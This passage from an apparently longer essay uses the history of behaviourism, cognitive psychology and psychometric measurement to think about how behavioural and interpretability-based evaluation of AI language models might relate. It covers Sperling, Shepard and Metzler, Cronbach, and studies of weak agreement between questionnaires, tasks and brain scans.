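On this account, behavioural and interpretability researchers inform each other's work. The functional explanation gives interpretability researchers a retrieval step and a comparison step to look for. If they find that the model never compares anything, and instead produces "yes" when two names have often appeared together, behavioural researchers must give up their explanation, however well it fitted the answers. The view predicts that the two fields will divide the work but remain linked while the sketches are incomplete, and will unify once researchers have filled them in. It does not predict that one field will absorb the other, because the finished explanation must still cover what the whole system does and which capacities the parts contribute to.

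Piccinini and Craver's argument rests on the doubtful premise that every functional explanation is an unfinished mechanistic one. In the letter-counting test that Ku and colleagues describe, the experimenters predicted GPT-4's errors from its training alone, without dividing the model into capacities or assuming it had particular parts. Finding the circuit responsible would show how the model makes the mistake, but the original explanation does not need that detail. It applies to any network that learned to predict the same text, whatever its circuits. For explanations like this, a linked division of labour between behavioural and internal-state research could be permanent. Piccinini and Craver's argument is stronger for claims about steps inside the model, such as the claim that it retrieves a fact before it answers, because these are predictions about the mechanism that someone with access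 to the activations can check.

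## What happened in psychology when the study of behaviour and the study of mind divided

In the early twentieth century, psychologists split over whether to study behaviour alone or the mind behind it. Several writers on AI now treat that split as a precedent. It is a useful test case because more than a century has passed since it began, although historians still disagree about how it ended.

### The collapse of trained introspection

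The first experimental psychologists studied the mind by asking people to observe their own. In Wilhelm Wundt's laboratory in Leipzig, and later in Edward Titchener's at Cornell, observers looked at a colour or listened to a tone under controlled conditions and reported what they experienced. Titchener trained his observers at length to describe their sensations (a reddish patch, brighter on one side) rather than the object that caused them (an apple).

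Introspection produced conflicting reports when psychologists used it to study thinking. In the first decade of the twentieth century, observers in Würzburg reported that they could often judge a weight or answer a question without noticing any image or sensation that carried the thought. Titchener's observers tried similar tasks and reported faint images and bodily feelings. He concluded that the Würzburg observers had overlooked theirs. The Würzburg psychologists could equally say that he had trained his observers to find what his theory required. The dispute could not be settled because nobody had another way to measure thoughts.

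A central complaint of John B. Watson's 1913 manifesto for behaviourism was that introspective psychologists blamed the observer when a result failed to repeat, whereas physicists suspected the experimental conditions. Konigsberg recounts that Watson wanted psychology to become "a purely objective experimental branch of natural science" that aimed to predict and control behaviour, with no essential role for introspection. By 1924 Watson was denying that mental processes existed.

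Behaviourists did not all avoid unobserved quantities. Clark Hull's *Principles of Behavior* (1943) contained equations such as

*E* = *H* × *D*

where *H* is the strength of a habit, *D* is the animal's drive, and *E* is its tendency to respond. Nobody could see *H* or *D*, but Hull tied *H* to the number of rewarded trials and *D* to conditions such as hours without food. They were constructs, defined without any reference to mental states.

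B. F. Skinner had a different reason for setting inner states aside. He later called Watson's kind of position methodological behaviourism, because it rests on the claim that science has no access to inner states. His own radical behaviourism, as Konigsberg summarises it, accepts that they exist but denies that they explain anything. Suppose we say that someone drank a glass of water because she was thirsty. For Skinner, we then have to explain the thirst, which we do by pointing out that she has gone hours without water. But that fact already predicts the drinking, so knowing about the thirst doesn't help us predict or control it. A better instrument for detecting thirst would therefore have answered Watson's objection, but Skinner would still have rejected thirst as an explanation.

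Edward Tolman dissented while still calling himself a behaviourist. In an experiment published in 1930, he and Charles Honzik put rats through a maze once a day. Some always found food at the end, some never did, and a third group found it only from the eleventh day. Once the food appeared, the third group's errors fell almost immediately to the level of the rats that had been fed all along. They had evidently learned the layout during ten days without a reward. In *Cognitive Maps in Rats and Men* (1948), Tolman inferred from behavioural results like this that rats form something like an internal map. Konigsberg thinks other behaviourists tolerated such work because they could restate it in terms of stimulus and response.

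### Inferring mental steps from behaviour

Cognitive psychologists made that kind of inference routine. George Miller, one of their leaders, dated the symbolic start of the cognitive revolution to 11 September 1956. That day he presented a paper at a symposium at MIT, as did the linguist Noam Chomsky and Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, who wrote early AI programs. Computers gave psychologists a respectable way to talk about inner steps, because a program plainly has them and can be studied without introspection.

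George Sperling's partial-report experiment of 1960 began with something that introspection had suggested and could not prove. When people saw a grid of letters for a twentieth of a second, they could name only four or five, but they often insisted that they had seen more and had forgotten the rest while speaking. Sperling showed them three rows of four letters. Just after the letters disappeared, he played a high, medium or low tone that told them which row to report. They could name about three of the four letters in that row. Since they didn't know in advance which row he would ask for, they must have had about the same share of every row available when the tone sounded:

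letters available ≈ ¾ × 12 = 9

Sperling's method sampled what people had seen, much as an exam uses a few questions to sample what a student has learned. When he delayed the tone that told people which row of letters to report, performance fell, and after about a second the advantage over asking them to report every letter had almost vanished. He concluded that people briefly hold a visual record containing much more than they can report, and he estimated its size and how quickly it fades.

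In 1971 Roger Shepard and Jacqueline Metzler measured time instead of accuracy. They showed people pairs of drawings of objects built from cubes and asked whether the two objects were the same shape or mirror images. In the matching pairs, one object was a rotated copy of the other. People took about one second to recognise a match when the objects had the same orientation, and about another second for every 60 degrees of rotation between them. For an angle θ in degrees, the time in seconds was therefore roughly

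*T*(θ) ≈ 1 + θ/60

so a difference of 120 degrees took about three seconds. The slope was nearly the same whether the rotation was in the plane of the page or in depth. Shepard and Metzler inferred that people rotate a mental representation of the solid object at a fairly constant speed and then compare it with the other drawing.

These times rule out explanations in which people compare lists of features that stay the same when an object turns, such as the number of cubes in each arm, because the line would then be flat. They do not rule out a theory based on descriptions instead of pictures, since Anderson's argument about mental imagery applies here too.

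Watson's rules allowed both experiments, since participants looked at a display and responded, and the experimenters recorded the response and its timing. Cognitive psychologists changed what they were willing to infer from such data, and designed experiments in which different inner processes would produce different responses or response times.

### Whether one side won

*A Bibliometric Analysis of the Cognitive Turn in Psychology* (Engelen, Verhaegh and colleagues, 2023) describes how little historians agree about the usual story, in which the cognitive psychologists won. Some see a scientific revolution in which one framework displaced another, while others see a slow, piecemeal change. Some find much continuity between methodological behaviourism and cognitive psychology, and a few call the revolution an origin myth that cognitive psychologists invented to give themselves a shared identity.

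Skinner's successors continued their work under the name of behaviour analysis. They kept their own journals, including the *Journal of the Experimental Analysis of Behavior* and the *Journal of Applied Behavior Analysis*, and developed methods of treatment and teaching. In 1993 Friman, Allen and colleagues compared citations to four behaviourist journals with citations to four cognitive ones. They found that cognitive psychology had grown, but not at a revolutionary rate, and that it had not eclipsed behaviourism or psychoanalysis.

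Robins, Gosling and Craik reached a different conclusion in 1999. They searched for each school's keywords in psychology's four best-known general journals and in dissertations, and counted how often articles in the general journals cited each school's leading journals. On all three measures, cognitive psychology rose to become the most prominent school, while behaviourism and psychoanalysis declined. Neuroscience had barely risen, which surprised many readers.

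In *Prominent Schools or Other Active Specialties?* (2007), Spear objects that Robins and colleagues reported citations as raw numbers. As a share of all citations in the general journals, citations to the leading cognitive journals were tiny. The general journals most often cited each other and journals of social, clinical and developmental psychology. In 2004 the leading journals of those three areas together received only 5.8% of the citations, so no school or specialty dominated. Spear also doubts that general journals represent what most psychologists do, because clinicians and other practitioners read their own journals. Using a wider range of measures, he found that attention to neuroscience had grown much as attention to cognitive psychology had, and that a joint specialty, cognitive neuroscience, was emerging.

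Engelen and colleagues avoided having to decide which journals belong to which school. They took 332,498 articles from 529 psychology journals, published between 1946 and 1990, and recorded which authors other psychologists cited together. The strength of the link between two authors was proportional to

observed co-citations / co-citations expected by chance

so that two famous authors would not look closely related merely because everyone cited both of them. A program then grouped the authors into clusters for each five-year period. Behaviourists fell into one cluster and cognitive psychologists into another, and the structure of the network changed markedly between about 1955 and 1975. The studies of specialist journals had mostly missed this period, because the cognitive journals they relied on first appeared in the 1970s. Abburu and Mukherjee (2024), in *Cognitive Science is (largely)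 Psychological Science*, read the result as support for the usual story, with the cognitive school largely supplanting behaviourism by the late 1970s.

Behaviourists could lose their central place in psychology and still keep a working research community in behaviour analysis, because the field was growing. Engelen and colleagues' sample contains 6,915 articles from 1946–1950 and 66,705 from 1986–1990. If a school had published the same number of papers in both periods, its share would have fallen by about 90% without the loss of any researchers. In the terms proposed for AI evaluation, the result was two separate programmes of very unequal size.

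### Cronbach's other division

Psychologists were divided by method as well as by the argument over behaviour and mind. In his 1957 address *The Two Disciplines of Scientific Psychology*, Lee Cronbach distinguished experimental psychologists, who change people's conditions and compare average results, from correlational psychologists, who measure how people already differ. The experimenters treated differences between individuals as noise. The correlational psychologists, who developed intelligence and personality tests, paid little attention to what would happen if the conditions changed.

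Cronbach wanted to combine the two in studies of how treatments and personal traits interact. Take a teaching method *T* (0 for the old one, 1 for the new) and a student's ability *A*. The predicted exam result might be

*y* = *b*₀ + *b*₁*T* + *b*₂*A* + *b*₃(*T* × *A*)

An experimenter who ignores students' ability (*A*) sees only the average effect of the new teaching method, and a tester who ignores the method (*T*) sees only that abler students do better. If the interaction between ability and method (*b*₃) is large, the new method may help strong students and harm weak ones without either researcher noticing. By 1975 Cronbach was less hopeful, because studies of such interactions had given inconsistent results and each interaction might itself depend on further conditions.

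Both of Cronbach's disciplines relied mainly on behaviour, but sharing a type of evidence had not united them. Behavioural evaluation of AI has a similar division. Benchmark designers rank models, as testers rank people, while experimenters change the prompt and study how the answers change. Behavioural evaluators may therefore need to combine their own findings as well as connect them with internal measurements.

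### What became of cognitive science

From the 1970s onwards, some psychologists and their allies in other fields hoped that cognitive science would bring together psychology, AI, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology in a new science of the mind. It gained a journal, a society and university departments. In *What happened to cognitive science?*, Núñez, Allen and colleagues (2019) asked whether it had become one science. They examined where contributors to the journal *Cognitive Science* worked, which journals it cited and was cited by, which subjects the teachers in cognitive science departments had doctorates in, and what cognitive science undergraduates in North America had to study.

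Coltheart (2023), in *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*, quotes many of the figures from Núñez and colleagues. After 2000, fewer than 10% of authors' affiliations were with cognitive science departments or programmes, and more than half were with psychology. Computer science accounted for 8.5%, neuroscience 7%, philosophy 3% and anthropology 1%. Núñez and colleagues also examined the journals linked to *Cognitive Science* by citation in 2000, 2007 and 2014. These were mostly psychology journals. Neuroscience had only a weak presence, and anthropology and philosophy had none. The number of linked journals fell by 23% over the period, and computer science journals dropped out.

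*The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science* (Bender, 2019) reports that no teacher in the doctoral programmes studied had a background in anthropology, and that no programme required a course in it. It also reports that departments differed widely in which disciplines their staff came from, and that Núñez and colleagues found little agreement about what cognitive science students should learn.

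Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had remained multidisciplinary (a set of cooperating disciplines) and had failed to become interdisciplinary (one coherent field with its own theories). Psychology had largely absorbed its research. The researchers explained the failure using the philosopher Imre Lakatos's account of science, in which a successful research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members protect by adjusting less important hypotheses around it. The hard core of cognitive science was the idea that thinking is computation. Various schools within the field attacked this idea, and its defenders never developed enough surrounding hypotheses to protect it.

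Eleven commentaries followed in *Topics in Cognitive Science*, which the Cognitive Science Society also publishes. Bender, an anthropologist by background, accepts most of the data but thinks the outlook is better than Núñez and colleagues suggest. She examined the journal's themed contributions and found that 55 of them, or 12%, dealt with anthropology or culture or used anthropological methods. Of its 42 themed collections, 13 included some anthropology. The journal invites proposals from outside the mainstream, so these figures are better evidence of what editors can encourage than of what the field ordinarily produces.

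Bender's doubts about the citation measure are more damaging. Anthropologists prefer to publish in books, and when they write about thinking they often do so outside anthropology journals. In her example, an article by Astuti and Harris in *Cognitive Science*, over half of the 51 references were anthropological, but only two had appeared in anthropology journals. There are also far fewer anthropologists than psychologists. And once an idea from one discipline is widely shared, citations no longer show where it came from, so citation counts can miss successful integration.

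In *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, Schunn (2019) criticises the statistics and the standard of success used by Núñez and colleagues. They grouped journals with a method that always produces a tree, with each journal on one branch. A field that connects several disciplines should not fit on one branch, so the method was bound to hide part of what they were looking for. Lakatos's account of success fits physics much better than it fits young sciences. Cognitive psychologists still disagree about whether people forget mainly because memories decay or because other memories interfere with them, so cognitive psychology would also fail a standard that demands a settled core.

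McShane, Bringsjord and colleagues (2019), in *Response to Núñez et al.'s (2019) 'What happened to cognitive science?'*, reject the criteria and say that research and teaching in the field are thriving. Even if they are, Núñez and colleagues could still be right, because a field can produce much good work without a common theory. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, disputes that cognitive science was ever meant to have one. Coltheart reports that she asked two founders, Don Norman and Allan Collins, whether they had intended cognitive science to have a cohesive subject matter, and both said no. Collins remembered only wanting a journal for the theoretical links between AI, psychology and computational linguistics.

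In their 2020 reply to critics, as quoted by Coltheart, Núñez and colleagues still distinguished collaboration from "a cohesive interdisciplinary field" and repeated that cognitive science had achieved only collaboration. On this point, the two sides mostly disagree about what counts as a failure.

Later evidence supports the claim about psychology's dominance. Abburu and Mukherjee found that 57% of first authors in two cognitive science journals from 2012 to 2022 came from psychology departments, compared with 59% in *Psychological Science*. The most common topics also overlapped heavily, though cognitive scientists emphasised computational modelling more. Abburu and Mukherjee acknowledge that other researchers have reported growing interdisciplinarity.

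Coltheart thinks an author's department is poor evidence of a paper's content, so he read all 131 papers that *Cognitive Science* published in 2021. By his count, 54 (41%) drew on only one discipline. The other 77 combined disciplines, and all of them drew on psychology. Linguistics appeared in 38 and AI in 26, but cognitive neuroscience in only 8. He is content with this because he regards psychology as the hub of the field and the other disciplines as spokes. He admits that other readers might classify some papers differently.

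The low figure for neuroscience matters most for a comparison with AI, where the open question is how to connect behaviour with internal states. Researchers in this flagship journal rarely used evidence from the brain. But Spear had found that psychologists were paying increasing attention to neuroscience and that cognitive neuroscience was becoming its own specialty. Behavioural and brain research could therefore become more closely connected without cognitive science as a whole becoming more coherent. Gentner, whom Coltheart quotes, expects the most productive exchanges to involve two disciplines, or three at most. Linking behavioural and internal-state evaluation would involve two. Both groups also study the same models, whereas a linguist may care about language for its own sake and an anthropologist about a particular society.

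### Whether psychology itself can be unified

Even if psychology absorbed much of cognitive science, many psychologists doubt that psychology is itself a single science. George Miller compared it to an intellectual zoo and joked that a large department teaches everything from optics to philosophy and, when time permits, psychology. Spear draws on Sigmund Koch, who argued for decades that the discipline was not coherent and never would be, and who proposed calling it "the psychological studies". Koch attributed this to the complexity of the subject matter rather than to the field's immaturity. He thought psychologists could define and study it in many legitimate ways, each of which develops its own vocabulary.

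Arthur Staats thought that psychologists could unify their field, and the title of his 1999 article lists what he believed they needed: *Unifying Psychology Requires New Infrastructure, Theory, Method, and a Research Agenda*. The historian Christopher Green took the opposite view in *Why Psychology Isn't Unified, and Probably Never Will Be* (2015). Staats's proposal is at least a reminder that accumulating findings is not enough to unify a discipline. Someone has to connect them, and universities and journals have to reward that work.

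Spear adds that critics of psychology may overestimate how unified other sciences are. He thinks the search for a dominant school makes sense only if psychology is one discipline, and that cognitive psychology and neuroscience look more like new specialties that joined the old ones. If AI evaluation develops the same way, whether behavioural or internal methods will dominate may be the wrong question.

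### The lessons drawn for AI

Writers on AI have used this history to support different programmes. Konigsberg wants a cognitive revolution in evaluation. He compares Alan Turing to Watson, because Turing's test uses conversation alone to decide whether a machine thinks. In his account, later evaluators built their benchmarks on this standard of evidence without ever arguing for it. Psychologists could study thinking productively only after they abandoned a similar restriction, and Konigsberg expects the same to be true of AI researchers.

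Evaluators resemble behaviourists much more in the evidence they collect than in the conclusions they draw. Konigsberg's main complaint is that developers see a high score, for instance on a medical licensing exam, and announce that the model reasons about medicine. Watson would never have said that, because he wanted psychologists to stop talking about reasoning and report what the subject did. If evaluators take a test score as proof of reasoning, a return to strict behaviourism would correct the mistake as surely as a cognitive revolution would.

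The experiments that made the cognitive revolution successful also weaken Konigsberg's case that no purely behavioural evaluation can justify a claim about inner processes. Sperling, Shepard and Metzler learned about such processes through behaviour alone. They did better than their predecessors because they worked out what behaviour each possible process would produce, then arranged conditions in which those predictions differed. The closest equivalent in AI is the controlled experiment on a model's answers, such as the letter-counting test that Ku and colleagues describe. History still gives Konigsberg good support for demanding better theories of inner processes.

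Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, apply the same story to research on the internals of networks. They say that most work on deep learning, including much of interpretability, still rests on a behaviourist assumption. Feature attribution, for example, identifies which parts of an input affected an output, such as the pixels that led a network to label a picture "dog". A counterfactual explanation finds what would have to change in the input to produce a different output. Davies and Khakzar call these methods behaviourist because their purpose is to explain outputs rather than to discover what the network has learned.

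They see the revolution in mechanistic interpretability, which they divide into two kinds. Semantic interpretation looks for the properties a network represents, for example by training a probe to tell nouns from verbs. Algorithmic interpretation looks for the operations the network performs on those representations, usually by finding circuits. The distinction helps anyone trying to connect internal findings with behaviour, since a successful probe identifies what a network represents but not what the network does with it.

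The historical parallel is loose, though. Davies and Khakzar themselves write that the behaviourist and mechanistic approaches to neural networks emerged concurrently, in the early years of modern deep learning, when some researchers were mapping which pixels mattered to an output and others were examining the activations of single neurons. Neither approach was already established for the other to overthrow, as a revolution would require. Cognitive psychologists also inferred representations without observing them, whereas researchers who record activations are doing something closer to neuroscience. Davies and Khakzar recommend something milder than their title suggests. They call the two approaches complementary and want each to keep informing the other, which amounts to a division of labour.

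A radical behaviourist can draw the opposite lesson. Chomsky argued that people could not learn language by simple association, yet language models have acquired an impressive command of it from training that strengthens whatever connections improve their predictions. To the behaviourist, this training resembles the law of effect, the principle that behaviour becomes more frequent when its consequences are good. The activity of a network's hidden layers is then covert behaviour, shaped by the same history as the outputs. If many internal structures could have produced the same behaviour, the behaviourist considers it a waste of effort to trace the one that did, and would instead explain a model by its architecture, capacity and training.

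This argument is right that training explains a good deal, and the letter-counting errors show that knowing how a model was trained can even make its mistakes predictable. The case against Chomsky is weaker, because models learn from far more text than any child hears, and a network's ability to learn language by prediction does not show that children learn it that way. The conclusion that internals are not worth studying is weaker still. Two networks with the same record of good behaviour in training may act differently in a situation new to both, and the difference between them would have to lie in their weights.

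Skinner's argument about thirst also assumed that the experimenter knew how long the subject had gone without water. An evaluator seldom has comparable knowledge of a language model. Developers often keep training data secret, and nobody can read trillions of words to calculate what a model will do next. Evaluators who measure a model's activations might therefore foresee behaviour that nobody had managed to predict from its history. Skinner could still say that activations add nothing in principle, since the weights and the prompt already determine them. Researchers can test whether activations help in practice by comparing predictions made with and without them.

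### Where the analogy fails

The most important difference between AI evaluation and early psychology is that researchers can read and alter a network's internals directly. Titchener could not show his observers' mental images to a colleague in Würzburg, but two laboratories that run the same weights on the same prompt will record the same activations, apart from small rounding differences. Watson's objection to private evidence therefore does not apply to internal-state evaluation. It still applies to a model's reports about its own states, which resemble introspection far more than a probe does.

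Interpretability researchers can also suppress a direction in a model's activations and ask the question again to see whether the answer changes. When Titchener's observers reported a faint image while judging a weight, he had no way to remove the image and see whether the judgement changed. AI researchers therefore need not spend decades, as psychologists did, proposing inner processes that they can test only through more behaviour. Access to a model's internals does not guarantee agreement, however. Rival interpretations survived even in Méloux and colleagues' tiny networks, so researchers who agree on the measurements could still have a modern version of the Würzburg dispute over what the activations mean.

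Models also give behavioural experimenters more control than human participants do. A person who has seen one of Sperling's displays has had practice by the time she sees the next. An experimenter who has a model's weights can return it to exactly the same state before every trial, or ask a thousand identical copies a thousand slightly different questions. But the experimenter can learn little from a model's response times, the kind of measurement on which Shepard and Metzler based their whole case.

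Psychologists could also assume that their participants resembled each other and the psychologists studying them. Turing defended his test by pointing out that we cannot check other people's inner states either. Konigsberg replies that when a person says she is in pain, we have more evidence than her words, because we also know that she has a nervous system, a body that can be injured and a childhood in which she learned what pain is. None of this supports the same inference about a language model. An evaluator who infers a human-like process from human-like answers assumes a similarity that has to be established separately, and internal measurements are one way to look for it.

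Psychologists could spend the twenty years from 1955 to 1975 changing their theories and still be studying the same subject, because human brains stayed much the same. Developers now replace their leading AI models within months, so if researchers took as long to change their theories, most of the models they began with would be out of use by the time they finished.

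## How well behaviour, self-report and brain measures agree in people

Psychologists often study a trait such as impulsiveness by asking people how impulsive they are, timing the same people on tasks that call for restraint and, since the 1990s, scanning their brains. Comparing these measurements is the closest human counterpart to comparing an AI system's behaviour with its activations. The measurements mostly disagree for traits such as self-control and willingness to take risks, but for the perception of colour and motion they agree so well that scientists have used one kind to predict another.

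### How to check whether two instruments measure the same thing

Psychologists can't check an anxiety questionnaire against a known standard, the way a bathroom scale can be checked against a standard weight. In *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests* (1955), Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl explained how to test such instruments without one. A psychologist predicts how the construct, in this case anxiety, should relate to other things, and then tests those predictions. For example, questionnaire scores should rise before an exam, and patients with panic attacks should score higher than other people. Construct validity is the degree to which the resulting evidence supports reading the score as a measure of anxiety. A successful prediction supports both the questionnaire and the theory behind it. If a prediction fails, the questionnaire may be bad, the theory may be wrong, or the experiment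 may have tested the prediction badly.

In 1959, Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed a more specific check, the multitrait-multimethod matrix, in which researchers measure at least two traits by at least two methods and compare all the correlations. (A correlation of 1 means two scores rise together in a perfect straight line, and 0 means they have no straight-line relationship.) In this invented example, a group of people complete a questionnaire and a laboratory task for self-control, and another questionnaire and task for empathy.

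| | Self-control questionnaire | Empathy questionnaire | Self-control task | Empathy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-control questionnaire | (0.70) | | | |
| Empathy questionnaire | 0.55 | (0.70) | | |
| Self-control task | 0.25 | 0.10 | (0.70) | |
| Empathy task | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.55 | (0.70) |

The numbers in brackets are reliabilities, which show how consistent each measure's results are when people take it again. The two measures of self-control correlate at 0.25, compared with 0.10 for the self-control questionnaire and the empathy task, so both probably capture something of the trait. But the two questionnaires correlate at 0.55, even though they are about different traits. Someone's answers about self-control therefore predict her answers about empathy better than they predict her performance on the self-control task. These instruments fail Campbell and Fiske's criterion that two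 measures of the same trait should correlate more highly than two questionnaires about different traits.

We can estimate how badly they fail by supposing that every score is the sum of a trait, a method effect (such as a habit of describing oneself favourably) and random error, all independent of each other. Let *t* be the share of the variation that comes from the trait, *m* the share that comes from the method, and ρ the correlation between the two traits. Then

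same trait, different methods: *t* = 0.25

different traits, different methods: ρ*t* = 0.10

different traits, same method: ρ*t* + *m* = 0.55

which gives ρ = 0.4 and *m* = 0.45. The method contributes nearly twice as much to each score as the trait does, and the remaining 0.30 is error. The reliability of 0.70 is the sum of *t* and *m*, because people who flatter themselves on a questionnaire in March will probably do so again in June. A measure can therefore be repeatable mainly because its bias is repeatable. A researcher who used only questionnaires would find a strong relationship between self-control and empathy, most of it due to the shared format. Two probes trained on the same set of sentences could agree for a similar reason.

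### Questionnaires and laboratory tasks

For *Uncovering the structure of self-regulation through data-driven ontology discovery* (2019), Eisenberg, Bissett and colleagues recruited 522 adults online and gave them 37 tasks and 22 questionnaires. Most of these concerned self-regulation, the ability to control one's behaviour in pursuit of longer-term goals. In the stop-signal task, for example, people respond to a shape as quickly as they can but must hold back if a signal follows it. The researchers also deliberately included measures of other traits and abilities. The tasks yielded 129 scores and the questionnaires 64.

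Eisenberg and colleagues tried to predict each task or questionnaire score from all the others of the same kind, and then from all those of the other kind. Task and questionnaire scores could not predict each other. The researchers had hoped to describe all the psychological traits with one set of dimensions, but they needed two, with five dimensions for the tasks and twelve for the questionnaires.

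They then used these dimensions to predict how much people drank and smoked, their mental health, their income and other outcomes. The questionnaires accounted for 10% of the variation on average and 29% at best, while the tasks accounted for 1% on average and 6% at best. Some of the questionnaires' advantage may come from the shared method, because participants also reported the outcomes themselves. Eisenberg and colleagues point out that someone may call herself impulsive because she knows that she drinks heavily, in which case the questionnaire is just an indirect measure of her drinking. They concluded that self-regulation is not a coherent construct.

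Other traits show the same disagreement. *Why Are Self-Report and Behavioral Measures Weakly Correlated?* (Dang, King and Inzlicht, 2020) reviews large studies and meta-analyses of self-control, emotional intelligence, empathy, risk preference and creativity. The average correlations between what people reported and how they performed ranged from 0 to 0.20.

The evidence on risk preference is especially detailed. In *Risk preference shares the psychometric structure of major psychological traits*, Frey, Pedroni and colleagues (2017) had 1,507 adults in Basel and Berlin spend a day completing 39 measures. Some came from questions about people's willingness to take risks, and others from questions about how often they did risky things, such as smoking or gambling. The remaining nine came from tasks, nearly all with real money at stake. In one task, a person earns more with each pump of a virtual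 balloon but loses the money if it bursts.

Answers about willingness to take risks correlated with behaviour in the tasks at only 0.06 on average. The tasks correlated with each other at only 0.08, compared with 0.20 among the questions about willingness. When the researchers ranked everyone from most to least daring on each task and averaged the ranks, the result looked almost like random ranking. A general factor of risk preference emerged from the questions about willingness and risky habits, but it accounted for almost none of the variation in the tasks. Economists have often preferred such tasks because answers to questions have no consequences for the person giving them, but in this study the answers were more consistent than the behaviour.

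### Unreliable measures or different constructs

Part of the disagreement may be noise. Random error makes each score vary more but does nothing to make two scores vary together, so it pulls their correlation towards zero. This effect is called attenuation, and its size follows from the reliabilities:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of *x* × reliability of *y*)

Suppose that a questionnaire and a task measure traits that really correlate at 0.6, but the reliabilities are 0.4 and 0.5. The observed correlation will be about

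0.6 × √(0.4 × 0.5) = 0.6 × 0.447 ≈ 0.27

A researcher who squares this figure will think that the two traits share 7% of their variation, when they actually share 36%.

Many laboratory tasks are in fact unreliable. When 150 of Eisenberg and colleagues' participants repeated the battery, the average reliability was 0.80 for questionnaires and 0.45 for tasks. Dang and colleagues attribute this partly to what Hedge and colleagues called the reliability paradox. Psychologists designed many tasks to produce an effect in nearly everyone. In the Stroop task, people name the colour of the ink in which a word is printed, and they slow down when the word "red" appears in green. Because almost everyone slows down, the effect is easy to replicate, but for the same reason the task is poor at telling people apart. Reliability depends on

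variance between people / (variance between people + error variance)

Suppose people slow down by 80 milliseconds on average, the true effect varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 milliseconds, and the error in measuring each person's effect has a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds. Reliability is then 15² / (15² + 20²) = 225 / 625 = 0.36. Yet the average effect from 25 people would be sixteen times its standard error, which is strong evidence that the effect is real. If all the error came from variation between trials, doubling the number of trials would halve the error variance and raise the reliability to 0.53.

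Noise cannot explain the whole gap, however. Frey and colleagues retested 109 people after six months and found average reliabilities of 0.68 for questions about willingness to take risks and 0.46 for tasks. Putting their averages into the formula gives a rough corrected correlation of

0.06 / √(0.68 × 0.46) ≈ 0.11

Noise alone could reduce a true correlation of 0.6 to 0.06 only if the product of the two measures' reliabilities were 0.01, and here it is about 0.31. When Frey and colleagues corrected the correlation between each pair of measures for unreliability, the correlations rose, some of them implausibly far because the tasks were so unreliable, but the gap between tasks and self-reports remained. Eisenberg and colleagues combined noisy task scores into reliable factors, but these still predicted very little about people's lives.

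The other explanation is that questionnaires and tasks measure different things under one name. Dang and colleagues say that a task usually shows what people can do when they try their best in a strange and tightly controlled situation, while a questionnaire asks what they usually do. They cite a study in which "dark" personality traits, such as narcissism and psychopathy, were unrelated to performance on reliable tests of empathy but strongly related to self-reported empathy. This suggests that people with these traits can empathise but are not disposed to. This is plausible, though the traits and self-reported empathy may also correlate because both are measured by self-report.

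The period a measurement covers also matters. *Revisiting the relationship between impulsivity, apathy, and action control*, which reports a stop-signal experiment, found moderate evidence that most of the correlations between task scores and questionnaires were absent, rather than just failing to detect them. One explanation discussed in the paper is that a task captures a few minutes of behaviour, while even a questionnaire about the past four weeks averages over many situations. Dang and colleagues describe a study in which a similar task was useful for measuring a passing state but not a lasting trait. Changes in a person's performance predicted whether they would snack in the next hour, but differences between people did not predict who snacked more.

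If the constructs differ, asking which method is right is a mistake. Friedman and Banich (2019), in *Questionnaires and task-based measures assess different aspects of self-regulation*, argue that psychologists need both, and that claims that questionnaires are better for studying individual differences are probably overstated. Questionnaires have some independent support. Frey and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of impulsivity in which reports by people who knew the participant correlated at about 0.5 with the participant's own reports and at about 0.1 with tasks. These people may share some of the participant's mistaken beliefs about herself, but they can also see how she behaves.

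Weak agreement between measures therefore reflects both unreliability and differences in the constructs measured, and the share due to each varies between measures. *A systematic review and meta-analyses of the temporal stability and convergent validity* (Bagaïni, Liu and colleagues, 2025) pooled data on 358 measures of risk preference from 579,114 respondents. Stability over time varied considerably both within and between types of measure, so a psychologist who wants to correct for noise needs the reliability of the specific measure used.

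### Brain scans and differences between people

Brain scans might help show which behavioural measure is better. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen that accompany nerve cell activity. Researchers often measure these changes in a chosen brain region under two conditions, such as looking at frightened faces and looking at geometric shapes, and use the difference as the person's score.

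These scores are also hard to repeat. In *What Is the Test-Retest Reliability of Common Task-Functional MRI Measures?*, Elliott, Knodt and colleagues (2020) collected 90 fMRI experiments that had scanned people more than once. The average reliability was 0.397 in the 77 experiments that reported every value calculated. The other 13 reported only values above some minimum, which raised their average to 0.705.

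Elliott and colleagues also analysed two newer sets of scans, in which 45 and 20 people had repeated a total of eleven common tasks after a few months. Each task strongly activated its target region on average across people, but the reliability of individual differences in that activation ranged from 0.067 to 0.485. The scanners did not cause the low reliability, since they measured the thickness of the cortex with a reliability of about 0.95. The tasks had the same weakness as the Stroop task, because neuroscientists had chosen them for producing a similar response in everyone. Elliott and colleagues connect this with Cronbach's division between experimental and correlational psychology, since researchers had taken tasks from experimental work and used them in correlational studies.

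At a reliability of 0.397, a study would need more than 214 people for an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.3 with behaviour, even if it measured behaviour perfectly. The median fMRI sample was 28.5 people. Not all fMRI measures are this unreliable, though. In *Functional MRI Can Be Highly Reliable*, Kragel, Han and colleagues (2021) replied that reliability depends on what researchers measure, and Elliott and colleagues had already recommended using patterns across the whole brain instead of single regions.

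Marek, Tervo-Clemmens and colleagues (2022), in *Reproducible brain-wide association studies require thousands of individuals*, avoided the problem of small samples by using three data sets with about 50,000 people in total. Their main analysis covered 3,928 children aged nine and ten. They related the thickness of the cortex and the connections between brain regions to 41 measures, including tests of cognitive ability and mental health questionnaires. Two regions are connected in this sense if their activity tends to rise and fall together while the child rests.

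The median correlation, ignoring sign, was 0.01. Only 1% of the roughly 11 million correlations exceeded 0.06, and the largest that replicated in a separate sample was 0.16. With 25 participants, a typical number for such research, an estimate could miss the true correlation by about 0.5 in either direction. Two teams studying the same association could easily reach opposite conclusions, and journals would tend to publish the team that happened to find a large effect.

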